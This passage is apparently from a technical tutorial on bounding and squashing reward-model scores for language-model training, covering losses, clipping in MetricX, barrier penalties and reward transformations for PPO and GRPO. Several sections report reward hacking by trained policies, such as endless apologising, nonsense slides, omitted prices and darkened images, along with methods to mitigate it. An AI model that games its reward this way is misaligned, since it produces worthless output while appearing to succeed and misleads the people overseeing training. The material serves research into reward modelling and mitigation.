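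The integral runs from the score that would give the right output to the actual score. Its derivative with respect to the upper limit is the integrand at the actual score, so the slope of $\varphi$ does not appear in the gradient. The update is the delta rule with the squashed output in place of the score.

The matching loss is squared error for an unsquashed output, cross-entropy for the logistic function, and cross-entropy applied to $(1 + \tanh s)/2$ for tanh. If the output is the expected grade computed from one score and fixed thresholds, the matching loss is the logistic all-threshold loss, whose slope is the expected grade minus the true grade. A model such as WildReward, which trains on the sum of yes-or-no cross-entropies, can therefore return a bounded reward without the shrinking gradient.

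A clipped function is flat outside the range, so it has no inverse there and doesn't quite fit the definition. Starting the integral at the grade itself still gives a usable loss, which equals squared error inside the range and continues as a straight line outside it. A response with a grade of 1 and a score of 6.2 gets a gradient of 4, whereas squared error on the clipped output would give zero. If the grade is 5, the gradient is zero, so this loss never lowers the score of a response with the top grade for being too high.

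Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common use of the logistic pairing, an outcome reward model trained with cross-entropy to predict, at every token of a solution, the probability that the final answer will be correct. Lambert's code passes the raw score to a function that computes the sigmoid and the logarithm together, which avoids the kind of rounding error that can also make the ordered logit's loss infinite.

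Graded targets work the same way. A rating of 4 becomes a target of 0.75, and the cross-entropy gradient is $\sigma(s) - 0.75$. With enough data and a flexible network, squared error and cross-entropy both bring the output to the mean rating, so changing the loss affects how quickly the model reaches that mean and how its errors are distributed when it can't fit all the ratings.

If every rater gives a 5, the target is 1, which no finite score reaches, so training keeps raising the score, though ever more slowly. A developer can avoid this by mapping the grades to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 instead of spreading them from 0 to 1. A 5 then corresponds to a score of 2.2.

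### Local minima

Squared error on a squashed output can also trap training in a poor solution. Auer and colleagues proved that a single linear layer with a logistic output, $d$ inputs and $n$ examples can have as many as

$$\lfloor n/d \rfloor^{d}$$

local minima, where the brackets mean rounding down. Ten examples with two inputs can produce 25. A hundred examples with ten inputs can produce ten billion.

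One of their illustrations has a single weight $w$ and two examples, an input of 10 with a target of 0.55 and an input of 0.7 with a target of 0.25. (On a scale of 1 to 5, the targets are grades of 3.2 and 2.) The best weight is about 0.01, where the summed squared error is 0.064. Another minimum lies near −1.57, where the error is 0.30. Between them the error rises to 0.32, so gradient descent with small steps from $w = -1$ ends at the worse minimum, where the model fits the second example perfectly but gives the first an output of almost 0.

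This happens because the loss for one example is flat wherever its output is saturated. At a weight of −1.57, the first example's score is −15.7, so its error is large but barely changes with the weight, and the second example's minimum remains. With several inputs, examples that each use only one input produce separate sets of minima. Every combination of these is a minimum of the total loss, so the number of minima grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With cross-entropy, the same two examples have one minimum, near 0.01. Auer and colleagues show that a matching loss is always convex in the weights of a single layer, so it cannot have a poor local minimum.

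Their examples are worst cases. They also prove that when some setting of the weights fits every example exactly, there are no poor minima, and they leave open whether the number of minima grows exponentially on natural data. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and fewer than 4,096 rated responses, the formula gives zero, so it makes no useful prediction. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) reports that later work found that, with many inputs, random starting points can be very likely to lie in the basin of a poor minimum, but that result also uses data constructed to be difficult.

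The choice of loss can make the training problem convex only if the developer freezes the language model and trains just the last layer. Flat gradients are probably a more important practical reason than non-convexity to avoid squared error on a squashed output. The matching loss removes both problems in the last layer without extra computation.

### Compression at the ends of the scale

Even with a matching loss, a bounded output can change only a little or not at all near the ends of its range. The table shows the values of the four outputs on a scale of 1 to 5. Here the clipped output is $3 + s$, and the thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3.

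| Score | Logistic | Tanh | Clipped | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.52 | 4.93 | 5 | 3.95 |
| 4 | 4.93 | 5.00 | 5 | 4.68 |
| 6 | 4.99 | 5.00 | 5 | 4.94 |

Under the logistic output, raising the score from 0 to 2 adds 1.52 to the predicted grade, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.06. In exact arithmetic, squashing preserves the order of the scores, except under clipping, but rounding can create ties. Developers often run large models in bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of 1/32 between 4 and 8. Scores of 6 and 7 give outputs of 4.990 and 4.996, which both round to 5. The raw scores stay distinct, so a developer who only needs a ranking should keep them.

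Cross-entropy partly compensates for the compression. After subtracting the lowest possible loss, the cross-entropy is 0.043 when the model predicts 4.6 for a mean rating of 4.9, but only 0.011 when it predicts 3.0 for a mean of 3.3. Both predictions are 0.3 too low, so squared error on the output is the same for each. Training with cross-entropy therefore does more to separate good responses from excellent ones, provided that the ratings separate them.

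*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) reports that every automatic translation metric it tested agreed less with human scores among high-quality translations than among all translations. The paper suggests that this is because human scores for the best translations lie in a narrow range and are often tied. A similar drop in a reward model isn't necessarily caused by squashing. Apart from rounding, the raw score and the squashed output have the same rank correlation with human ratings, so if it is low for both, the cause is the ratings or how the model was trained.

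### The 0.73 limit

Bounded scores cause a different problem when a developer trains them on comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model sees only the difference between two scores, and if both lie between 0 and 1, that difference can't exceed 1. The highest preference probability the model can express is then

$$\sigma(1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

If 95% of raters prefer D to A in the wine example, the scores would have to differ by 2.94. The model can at best score D close to 1 and A close to 0, which leaves a loss of at least 0.31 on every pair where the rater chose D. The loss still has a slope of −0.27 with respect to the difference, so training keeps pushing both outputs towards their limits, where they saturate. A pair in which 75% of raters prefer one response ends up with almost the same scores, because its ideal difference of 1.10 is also out of reach, so the scores no longer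 distinguish a clear preference from an overwhelming one.

The limit depends on the range. Tanh outputs between −1 and 1 allow a probability of 0.88, and outputs on a scale of 1 to 5 allow 0.98. A developer can also divide the difference by a constant $T$, known as a temperature:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_c - s_r}{T}\right)$$

With $T = 0.2$ and scores between 0 and 1, the highest possible probability is $\sigma(5) = 0.993$. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) lists this loss among several variants tested against plain Bradley-Terry. For an unbounded linear score, the temperature changes the effective step size during training and the spread of the final scores, but not what the model can express, since the weights can grow or shrink to cancel it.

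The limit arises because the Bradley-Terry model assumes noise of a fixed size. A difference of 1 is small compared with that noise, so the worse response still often wins. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proves that Bradley-Terry is a special case of a more general model, in which each response's rating is drawn at random and the probability of preferring a response is the probability that its rating is higher. In the general model, the network can also reduce the noise. If it puts all the probability for one response on a rating of 9 and all of it for another on 8, the first always wins, even though the ratings are bounded and only one step apart.

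### Clipping in MetricX

Google's MetricX models are regression models that score translations. Their developers have changed the clipping from version to version, and the different versions show several places where a developer can clip and why the place matters.

In *MetricX-23*, Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) clipped the training labels. Non-expert raters had scored translations from 0 to 100, and the researchers standardised the ratings for each rater. Most of the standardised ratings lay between −1 and 1, but they ranged from about −17 to 5. Under squared error, a label of −17 with a prediction of 0 adds as much loss as 289 labels missed by 1. Clipping all labels to the range from −1 to 1 reduces this to the loss of one such label. The output stays linear, so no gradient vanishes, but a poor translation and a disastrous one can have the same label.

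The table shows the Pearson correlation with professional ratings (multiplied by 100), averaged over three runs.

| | Labels unclipped | Labels clipped |
|---|---|---|
| Single translations, English to German | 47.1 | 46.9 |
| Single translations, Chinese to English | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| Whole systems, English to German | 85.6 | 83.2 |
| Whole systems, Chinese to English | 98.0 | 97.3 |

Clipping clearly helped in one row. The difference in the first row is within the variation between runs, and the scores for whole systems fell. Perhaps occasional very bad outputs matter when comparing systems, and clipping hides how bad they were. Juraska and colleagues still used clipped labels in all the models they submitted.

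The next version also clipped its output. It was trained to predict a penalty score from professional raters, who add about 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, up to 25. Google's model card for the released version, *MetricX-24 (XXL)*, explains that the model clips its scores to between 0 and 25 because a regression model can otherwise predict values outside that range.

Clipping only at prediction time doesn't harm training and can't increase a prediction's error. If every rating lies between 1 and 5, moving a prediction of 5.8 to 5 brings it closer to any possible rating. Clipping does create ties, but some are correct, since two flawless translations deserve the same score.

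Clipping the output inside the training loss is much riskier. A newly added linear layer usually gives scores near 0. On a scale of 1 to 5, these are all clipped to 1, so the gradient of the squared error is zero for every response and the model never learns. Starting the constant $b$ at the mean grade prevents this, but a response's score can still drift out of range later. That response then provides no gradient to correct its score, even if its grade is at the opposite end of the scale. The score stays out of range until updates from other responses happen to bring it back.

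### Responses beyond the best one rated

A bounded output leaves little room to score a new response above the best rated ones. If the upper bound is 5 and the best response in the data has an output of 4.98, a much better response can score at most 0.02 higher. A linear output could rise to 5.8 or 7.

The old limit of 25 no longer suited MetricX-25's training data, because raters had begun to score longer passages and their penalties were no longer capped. A document with eight major errors now had a penalty of 40, which clipping would have reduced to the penalty for five. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, therefore stopped clipping these penalties and the model's output, though they still clipped the standardised non-expert ratings in the first stage of training to limit outliers. They expected the wider range to improve agreement on long passages but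 didn't test it separately. MetricX-25 did better than its predecessor on single passages, but it was also built on a new language model, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the wider range.

Their ratings went beyond 25, but most rating scales have no such extension. If nobody can give more than a 5, no label supports the difference between a score of 5.8 and one of 7. The linear model extrapolates from differences between lower grades, such as more correct steps, more detail or a politer tone, as if more of the same kept adding value. That may be true for the first extra step but not for the tenth. A bounded output builds in a different assumption, that value levels off near the top of the scale, but neither assumption comes from the ratings.

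The bounded output can also fit ordinary grades better. In the earlier example of cleaning steps, including the answer with 20 steps flattened the least-squares line for all the others. That answer had a grade of 4, and a squashed output could have returned just under 5 for it, an error of about 1.

### When the label is wrong

The small gradient that slows learning also protects a model against some mistaken labels. If a rater carelessly gives a grade of 1 to a good response that the model scores at 4, the gradient is 0.017 under squared error with a logistic output and 0.98 under cross-entropy. Auer and colleagues note that squared error with a logistic output is bounded, so a single example can add only a limited amount to the total loss, however wrong the model is about it.

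The difference can be large when responses share weights. Suppose a model has one input, no constant and a logistic output. Nine responses have an input of 1 and a mean rating of 4.5. A tenth response has an input of 3 and a grade of 1.

| Loss | Predicted grade for the nine | Predicted grade for the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.46 | 4.98 |
| Cross-entropy | 3.44 | 4.18 |

If the 1 was a mistake, squared error gave the better result because it left the other predictions alone, while cross-entropy lowered nine correct predictions by a whole grade. But if the tenth response really was terrible (say, it recommended three times as much of a product that is harmless in small amounts), the model trained with squared error gives it almost the highest possible grade, and the gradient that should correct this is close to zero. The loss is the same whether the label or the prediction is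 wrong. Early in training, when a prediction is confident and far from the label, the prediction is more likely to be the error, which is a reason to start with the matching loss even if the labels are noisy.

If nine people give the same response a 5 and one gives it a 1, both losses are lowest when the model predicts the mean, 4.6. Saturation slows the single 1's effect on training but doesn't remove it.

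### Penalties on extreme scores

A developer can keep the score linear and discourage extreme values with an extra term in the loss. This is most useful for models trained on comparisons, because their loss can keep falling as the scores grow. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for linear layers that order every pair correctly. As a result, two training runs can produce similar rankings on very different scales, depending on when each one stopped.

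The reward model in *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) uses a logarithmic barrier to hold scores between −5 and 5:

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = -\log(s + 5) - \log(5 - s), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{penalty}}}{\partial s} = \frac{2s}{25 - s^2}$$

The total loss is the comparison loss plus this penalty multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The stated aim is to keep scores stable and consistent across training runs. This consistency matters because policy optimisation settings, such as InternLM2's penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the starting model, suit only a certain spread of rewards.

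The penalty's slope is 0 at a score of 0, 0.38 at 3, 0.89 at 4 and 9.9 at 4.9. The penalty steepens without limit near the ends of the range, while the slope of a squashed output approaches 0 there. The penalty therefore strongly pushes back a score that has gone too far.

With a small barrier weight, scores settle well short of the limits. Suppose $\lambda = 0.02$ and all raters prefer one response to another. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the scores apart with a force of $1 - \sigma(d)$, and the barrier pulls each back towards zero. The forces balance at scores of about 2.6 and −2.6, where the model gives the preferred response a 99.4% chance of winning. The barrier therefore allows confident preferences, which confining scores to between 0 and 1 would not. It also fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, because adding 2 to both scores would raise the penalty.

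A variant in *Skywork-Reward* weakens the incentive to spread the scores in another way, by multiplying the Bradley-Terry loss by $\big(1 - 2\max(\sigma(d) - 0.5,\ 0)\big)^\gamma$. This factor is 1 for a wrongly ordered pair and approaches 0 for a pair the model orders correctly with high confidence. With $\gamma = 2$ and a score difference of 3, the slope of the loss falls from −0.047 to −0.0013. The scores can still grow, though much more slowly, and the loss has no term that shrinks them again.

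The barrier keeps all scores within fixed limits, whereas the threshold penalty in *Beyond Binary Preferences* can leave the scores of the highest- and lowest-graded responses unbounded. However, the barrier's logarithm is undefined outside those limits, so training fails if a score starts there or a large step carries it there. A penalty of $\lambda s^2$ avoids this problem and is easier to use, but it doesn't confine scores to a fixed range.

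These penalties act only on the responses in the training data. A tanh output stays below its limit for every input, but a linear score trained with a barrier can still be 8 for a response unlike any the raters saw.

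## Whether to bound the reward before policy optimisation

A developer can leave the score unbounded while fitting the reward model and squash it into a bounded range only when a policy starts to train on it. This avoids the near-zero gradients that can stall the fitting, and the squashing then changes only how much reward the policy gets for each response.

Applying a strictly increasing squashing function to one reward model's scores never changes which response best-of-n selects. But policy optimisation raises the average reward, and squashing can change which of two policies has the higher average. Suppose one policy always scores 2, and another scores 0 or 5 with equal chance. The second policy has the higher average on the raw scores (2.5 against 2), but the first has the higher average after a sigmoid is applied (about 0.88 against 0.75).

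| | Always 2 | 0 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean raw score | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean after the logistic function | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The second policy is better on raw scores but worse after squashing, because raising a score from 0 to 2 adds 0.38, while raising it from 2 to 5 adds only 0.11.

The result also depends on where zero lies. If every score is 5 lower, the first policy always earns −3 and the second earns −5 or 0. The logistic means are then 0.05 and 0.25, so the second policy is ahead again. Comparisons do not determine where zero lies, so squashing the scores of a Bradley-Terry model directly makes the ranking of the policies depend on an arbitrary constant. The usual remedy, known as centring, is to subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt before squashing.

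### How a policy finds very high scores

Every reward model overrates some responses. Policy optimisation makes high-scoring responses more common whether or not they deserve their scores, so overrated responses accumulate among the highest-scoring ones. The policy also drifts towards responses unlike any that people judged, where the reward model has to extrapolate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) attributes such errors to noisy labels and the tendency of networks to learn shortcuts such as length or phrasing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which the reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the policy kept apologising until training collapsed.

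*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives two more examples. One policy, asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, strung technical and celestial words together into nonsense. When a user asked another to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, it praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

They also checked how far high scores can be trusted. They converted each response's score lead over a reference response into a Bradley-Terry probability and compared it with how often a separate language model preferred the response. The two rose together up to a probability of about 0.8, above which the relationship weakened. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4, so most of the range above the reference was unreliable.

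Reward errors on the highest-scoring responses also harm training most. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the ideal result of training with a penalty for straying from the starting model. If the starting model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty strength is 0.1, the top tenth of responses ends up with 63% of the probability and the bottom tenth with less than 0.01%. This is a reason to distrust high scores, but it also counts against flattening them, because training then depends on distinguishing excellent responses from great ones.

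Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to make the reward more accurate at the top of the scale. GPT-4.1 wrote grading criteria for each prompt and refined them by comparing pairs of strong responses. On medical prompts, a policy trained on the refined criteria won 34.4% of comparisons with a stronger model, compared with 21.7% for one trained on the initial criteria. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons with the stronger model, and the experiment did not include a squashed reward.

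Best-of-n can suffer from overrated responses too, and there an increasing squash is no help. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers wrong answers whose scores have a lower mean than those of correct answers but a wider spread. Drawing more answers helps at first, then hurts. For normally distributed scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

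$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations for correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 answers. If they are 1 and 1.25, it takes about 3,000. Repairing the choice requires changing the order of the answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this by lowering the scores of responses that look unfamiliar, such as a long, wrong answer to a maths problem that the reward model had put in the 99.8th percentile.

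### Paying for the chance of beating a reference

Fu and colleagues call their method Preference as Reward (PAR). It centres the score on $M$ responses from the starting model, squashes each difference and averages the results:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's response beats that reference. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, so the differences between its reward and the references' rewards start near zero, where the logistic function is steepest.

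They argue that the reward should have fixed limits, and that it should grow fast at first and then level off. The reason for the limits comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict future reward by minimising squared error. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, and the policy's updates depend on those predictions.

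To test the first principle, they trained a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters on about 33,000 examples. The reward model ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly. Raising the penalty for straying from the starting model from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the average score but raised the win rate against the starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. Lowering the cap on the reward, for example by replacing every score above 5 with 5, had a similar effect.

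Their theorem adds little to this evidence. It limits the variance of the total discounted reward to at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ when the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1. At the discount they used, $\gamma = 0.999$, that limit is a million. A simpler argument works better, since the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25.

For the second principle, they compared the logistic function with tanh, steeper logistic functions and a polynomial approximation. Centred versions always did better than uncentred ones. They also tried $\sigma(3(x-3))$, where $x$ is the lead over the reference. This function is also bounded, but its slope at a lead of 0 is 0.0004, against 0.25 for PAR. With it, the policy learned slowly at first and later began to exploit the reward model. But the function is steepest at a lead of 3, well past the 1.4 where scores became unreliable. The test therefore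 doesn't separate the effect of slow early growth from the effect of giving the most reward to unreliable scores.

The main comparison covers nine ways of training with PPO, and the table shows their results after one pass through the data. The win rate is measured against the starting model and is corrected for length.

| Reward | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench score (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
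| Starting model, no PPO | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Divided by a running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |
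| Reward model with a separate output for length | 0.0% | 1.36 |
| Reward model with a penalty on its scores | 0.0% | 1.45 |

PAR did best, but rescaling by the minimum and maximum came close without squashing. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from shrinking reward differences, which makes the penalty for straying relatively stronger. Because the logistic function has a slope of at most 0.25, PAR makes the penalty at least 4 times as strong relative to the raw score, and 22 times as strong at a lead of 3. All methods used a penalty of 0.005, even though the same paper's test with raw scores had shown that a stronger penalty helps. A fairer comparison would tune the penalty for each method.

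A ceiling on the reward also achieves less when the penalty is weak. Under PAR, responses with leads of 3 and 5 receive rewards of 0.953 and 0.993. With a penalty of 0.005, the ideal policy still multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by $e^{0.041/0.005}$, or about 3,500. Squashing the reward slows the policy's movement towards very high scores, but the policy can still reach them with enough training. In the experiments, PAR kept its win rate through a second pass, while the win rates of the rescaled reward and the averaged model declined.

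Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between PAR and raw scores on other models, using a dataset of helpful dialogue. Under PPO, raw scores led to collapse on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and PAR prevented it. Qwen3 4B did not collapse with either. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that stopping training late does less harm.

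### The log-sigmoid and several rewards

The log-sigmoid reward in the table comes from Wang and colleagues, who derived it from a definition of what the policy should learn. Suppose the aim is to make each response more common in proportion to the chance that people would call it good. With a penalty of strength 1, training multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{u}$, where $u$ is the reward, and then rescales. The two agree if $u$ is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good. If "good" means better than a reference response, the Bradley-Terry model gives that chance, so

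$$u = \log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

For example, suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has 99.9%. Training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10, although people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses. Training on $u$ multiplies those odds by 1.01.

The log-sigmoid and PAR treat high scores alike but differ for low ones. Slopes are in brackets.

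| Lead over the reference | PAR (one reference) | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 (0.02) | −4.02 (0.98) |
| −2 | 0.12 (0.10) | −2.13 (0.88) |
| 0 | 0.50 (0.25) | −0.69 (0.50) |
| 2 | 0.88 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| 4 | 0.98 (0.02) | −0.02 (0.02) |

Under PAR, a policy gains almost no reward by turning a terrible response into a bad one. The log-sigmoid preserves almost all of the difference in reward between the two, but it has no lower limit.

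Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on a small PaLM 2 model, with many penalty strengths for each reward. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one. The policy also relied less on two known shortcuts: formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the same transformation kept the policy performing only about as well as the starting model. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Wang and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from the starting model, whereas Fu and colleagues used one weak penalty throughout. The transformed reward's lack of a lower limit may also have made the critic less stable.

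The choice of reference reward matters as much as the choice of function. Wang and colleagues found that centring alone made no difference, as expected, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the ideal policy unchanged. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw reward. If the reference is too low, the reward levels off while responses are still poor, and if it is too high, every response falls on the nearly straight part of the curve, where the transformation has no effect. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals as the reference.

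Graded ratings can supply the cut-off directly. An ordered logit gives the probability of a grade above 3 as $\sigma(s - \theta_3)$, so a developer who counts 4s and 5s as good can use $\log\sigma(s-\theta_3)$ as the reward. This reward needs no reference response and applies the same standard to every prompt. A score fitted by squared error can't be interpreted as a probability in this way, so the derivation doesn't apply to it.

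The transformation also gives a way to combine rewards. If judgements on two properties are independent for a given response, the chance that it is good on both is the product of the two chances, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Suppose response X has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while response Y has 45% and 99%. The raw scores add up to 4.39 for both responses, because Y's very high harmlessness score makes up for its poor helpfulness score. Adding the transformed rewards favours X, whose chance of being good on both properties is $0.81/0.4455 \approx 1.8$ times Y's.

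The two properties may not be independent. If 60% of raters find a response good on both and the other 40% on neither, the chance of "both" is 60%, but multiplying the two separate probabilities gives 36%. Still, the combination did better than a weighted sum of raw scores in Wang and colleagues' tests. It also helped in best-of-n, because squashing each reward before adding them can change the order of the totals.

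### Centring and normalising within a group

GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt, has no critic. Because it subtracts the group's mean reward and usually divides by the standard deviation, adding a constant to all the rewards in a group or multiplying them by a positive number changes nothing, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes. The division can also cancel most of a squash:

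| Leads over the reference | Advantages from raw scores | Advantages after the logistic function |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.38, −0.40, 0.49, 1.30 |
| 0, 1, 2, 8 | −0.88, −0.56, −0.24, 1.69 | −1.49, −0.25, 0.55, 1.19 |

In the first group, the logistic function shrinks the range of rewards about 170 times, and the division restores it almost exactly. All four scores are in the unreliable region, yet the policy gets full-strength updates from them. In the second group, the squash matters because one response scores far higher than the rest. With only two responses in a group, the division leaves only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, so no increasing squashing function has any effect.

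PAR helped less under GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate with raw scores fell from about 68% to 52% during training, while the win rate with PAR ended near 62%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the benefit is smaller because GRPO has no critic to stabilise. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also contribute, since it removes PAR's strengthening of the penalty. Their experiments don't separate these explanations.

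Dividing by a small standard deviation can encourage reward hacking. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models for generated images often give nearly identical scores to every image in a group, so the division turns tiny differences into large updates. One policy's images became unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising. The paper replaced each score with a win rate between 0 and 1, the share of the other images in the group that the image beats according to a pairwise model.

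They credit the improvement partly to the larger variance of win rates, but dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that larger variance. If the pairwise comparisons rank four images consistently, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however similar the images are. Any four evenly spaced scores give the same advantages. The gain of 5.84 percentage points on their own benchmark more likely came from the pairwise model, if it judges close cases better than the model it replaced.

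A more direct remedy is to keep the subtraction and drop the division. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), this raised a Llama model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6% with a Bradley-Terry style reward. It made little difference on maths problems with rewards of 0 or 1. The paper's explanation is that a group's variance comes from both real differences and noise, so the division magnifies noise most when the real differences are small. Without the division, squashing the reward still affects the size of the updates.

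### When the reward goes flat

If updates can shrink, they can also become too small to teach the policy anything. Suppose a group's leads are −1, 0, 1 and 2 early in training and 4, 5, 6 and 7 later. The raw variance stays the same, but the variance after the logistic function falls from 0.054 to 0.000045. Under the bound proved by Razin and colleagues, this fall makes the minimum time for a given improvement about eleven times as long. They also proved that a reward model that teaches one policy well can give nearly equal rewards to another policy's outputs. With a squashed reward, the same difference can arise between early and late versions of a single policy.

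If the later leads are mostly errors, the developer wants slow learning, and Fu and colleagues recommend treating a plateau in the reward as a signal to stop. If the leads reflect real improvement, the squash wastes training. The clearest candidate for this second case is Qwen3 4B under GRPO, which showed no sustained reward hacking and finished with a win rate of about 84% on raw scores and 81% with PAR, though that gap is small enough to be chance.

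A hard ceiling creates exact ties, which normalisation can't undo. If a group's four responses score 5.2, 5.6, 6 and 7, a ceiling of 5 gives them all a reward of 5, so their advantages are zero. A logistic function keeps them in order, and normalisation then scales the remaining differences up into full-strength updates. Ties became common in *PAPO* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with rewards of 0 or 1 for correctness. The share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, and accuracy levelled off at the same time.

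A developer could keep the reward from going flat by recomputing the reference from the current policy, so that the steep part of the function moves up as the policy's scores rise. But then bounding the reward no longer stops the score from rising, because each gain raises the reference for the next one. The clipped reward in Fu and colleagues' comparison had limits that moved with a running mean in this way, and the policy trained on it did no better than the one trained on raw scores.

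## Testing the fitted model and recognising failures

Whether one reward model is better than another can depend on the test. The rater graded the four wine responses 1, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose Model 1 scores them 1.2, 3.6, 3.5 and 4.8, and Model 2 scores them −2, 0, 1 and 9. Each model's predicted grade is its score rounded to the nearest whole number (halves go up) and clipped to the scale.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
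|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.375 | 3.25 |
| Exact grade | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Within one grade | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Pairs in the right order | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Model 2 is better for best-of-n. With four draws from a system that gives each response equally often, the returned response has an average grade of 4.61 under Model 2 and 4.42 under Model 1, which sometimes scores B above C. Model 1 is better for a filter that drops everything below a 3, because it keeps B, C and D, as the rater would, while Model 2 drops B and C.

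Policy optimisation depends on the distances between scores. With a penalty of strength 1, the rater's grades would multiply the odds of D over C by 2.7. Model 1's scores would multiply them by 3.7, and Model 2's by about 3,000. The large increase does no harm here because D is the best response, but a bad response that got a 9 by mistake would dominate the policy just as quickly.

Model 2's fault is easier to repair than Model 1's. Converting Model 2's scores with the line 2.65 + 0.3 × score lowers its error from 3.25 to 0.70 without changing their order. A developer would fit this line on held-out ratings, not on four examples. Model 1 can't be repaired this way because no increasing function of its scores can put C ahead of B.

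Fitting thresholds to a model's scores doesn't always give accurate grades on real data. Yan and colleagues also trained a model on a ranking loss, which compares results for the same search and gives more weight to pairs that matter for the top of the list. On the Istella dataset, this model had a squared error of 545, against 0.12 for a model trained on squared error, yet it ranked better (0.731 against 0.712). With thresholds fitted to its scores, the ranking-loss model predicted the exact grade 57.1% of the time on Web30K, against 55.3% for the squared-error model, but only 29.9% of the time on Yahoo, against 50.9%. The ranking loss never compares results from different searches, so the level of the scores probably varied too much between searches for one set of thresholds to work.

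### What each measure favours

Mean absolute error favours losses that are minimised by predicting the median. For the earlier ratings of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, predicting the median gives an average error of 1.4, and predicting the mean gives 1.52, so a perfect squared-error model scores slightly worse than a model that predicts the median. Mean absolute error penalises Bradley-Terry models much more, because their scores have no fixed zero.

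Exact accuracy favours losses that push predictions towards the most common grade, such as cross-entropy with one probability per grade. Accuracy within one grade favours losses that discourage large errors, such as the all-threshold loss, but it can be high even when the model has learned nothing useful. If 80% of the ratings are 3, 4 or 5, a model that always predicts 4 scores 80%, so the result should be reported with a baseline.

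Rank correlation depends on whether the developer ranks responses within each prompt or across all prompts. Suppose two prompts each have responses graded 1, 2 and 3, and a Bradley-Terry model scores them 1, 2 and 3 on one prompt and 11, 12 and 13 on the other. The correlation is 1 within each prompt but only 0.48 across all six responses. The within-prompt correlation matters for best-of-n, and the correlation across prompts matters for filtering. Accuracy on pairs from the same prompt is closest to what the Bradley-Terry loss trains, but it ignores the size of errors.

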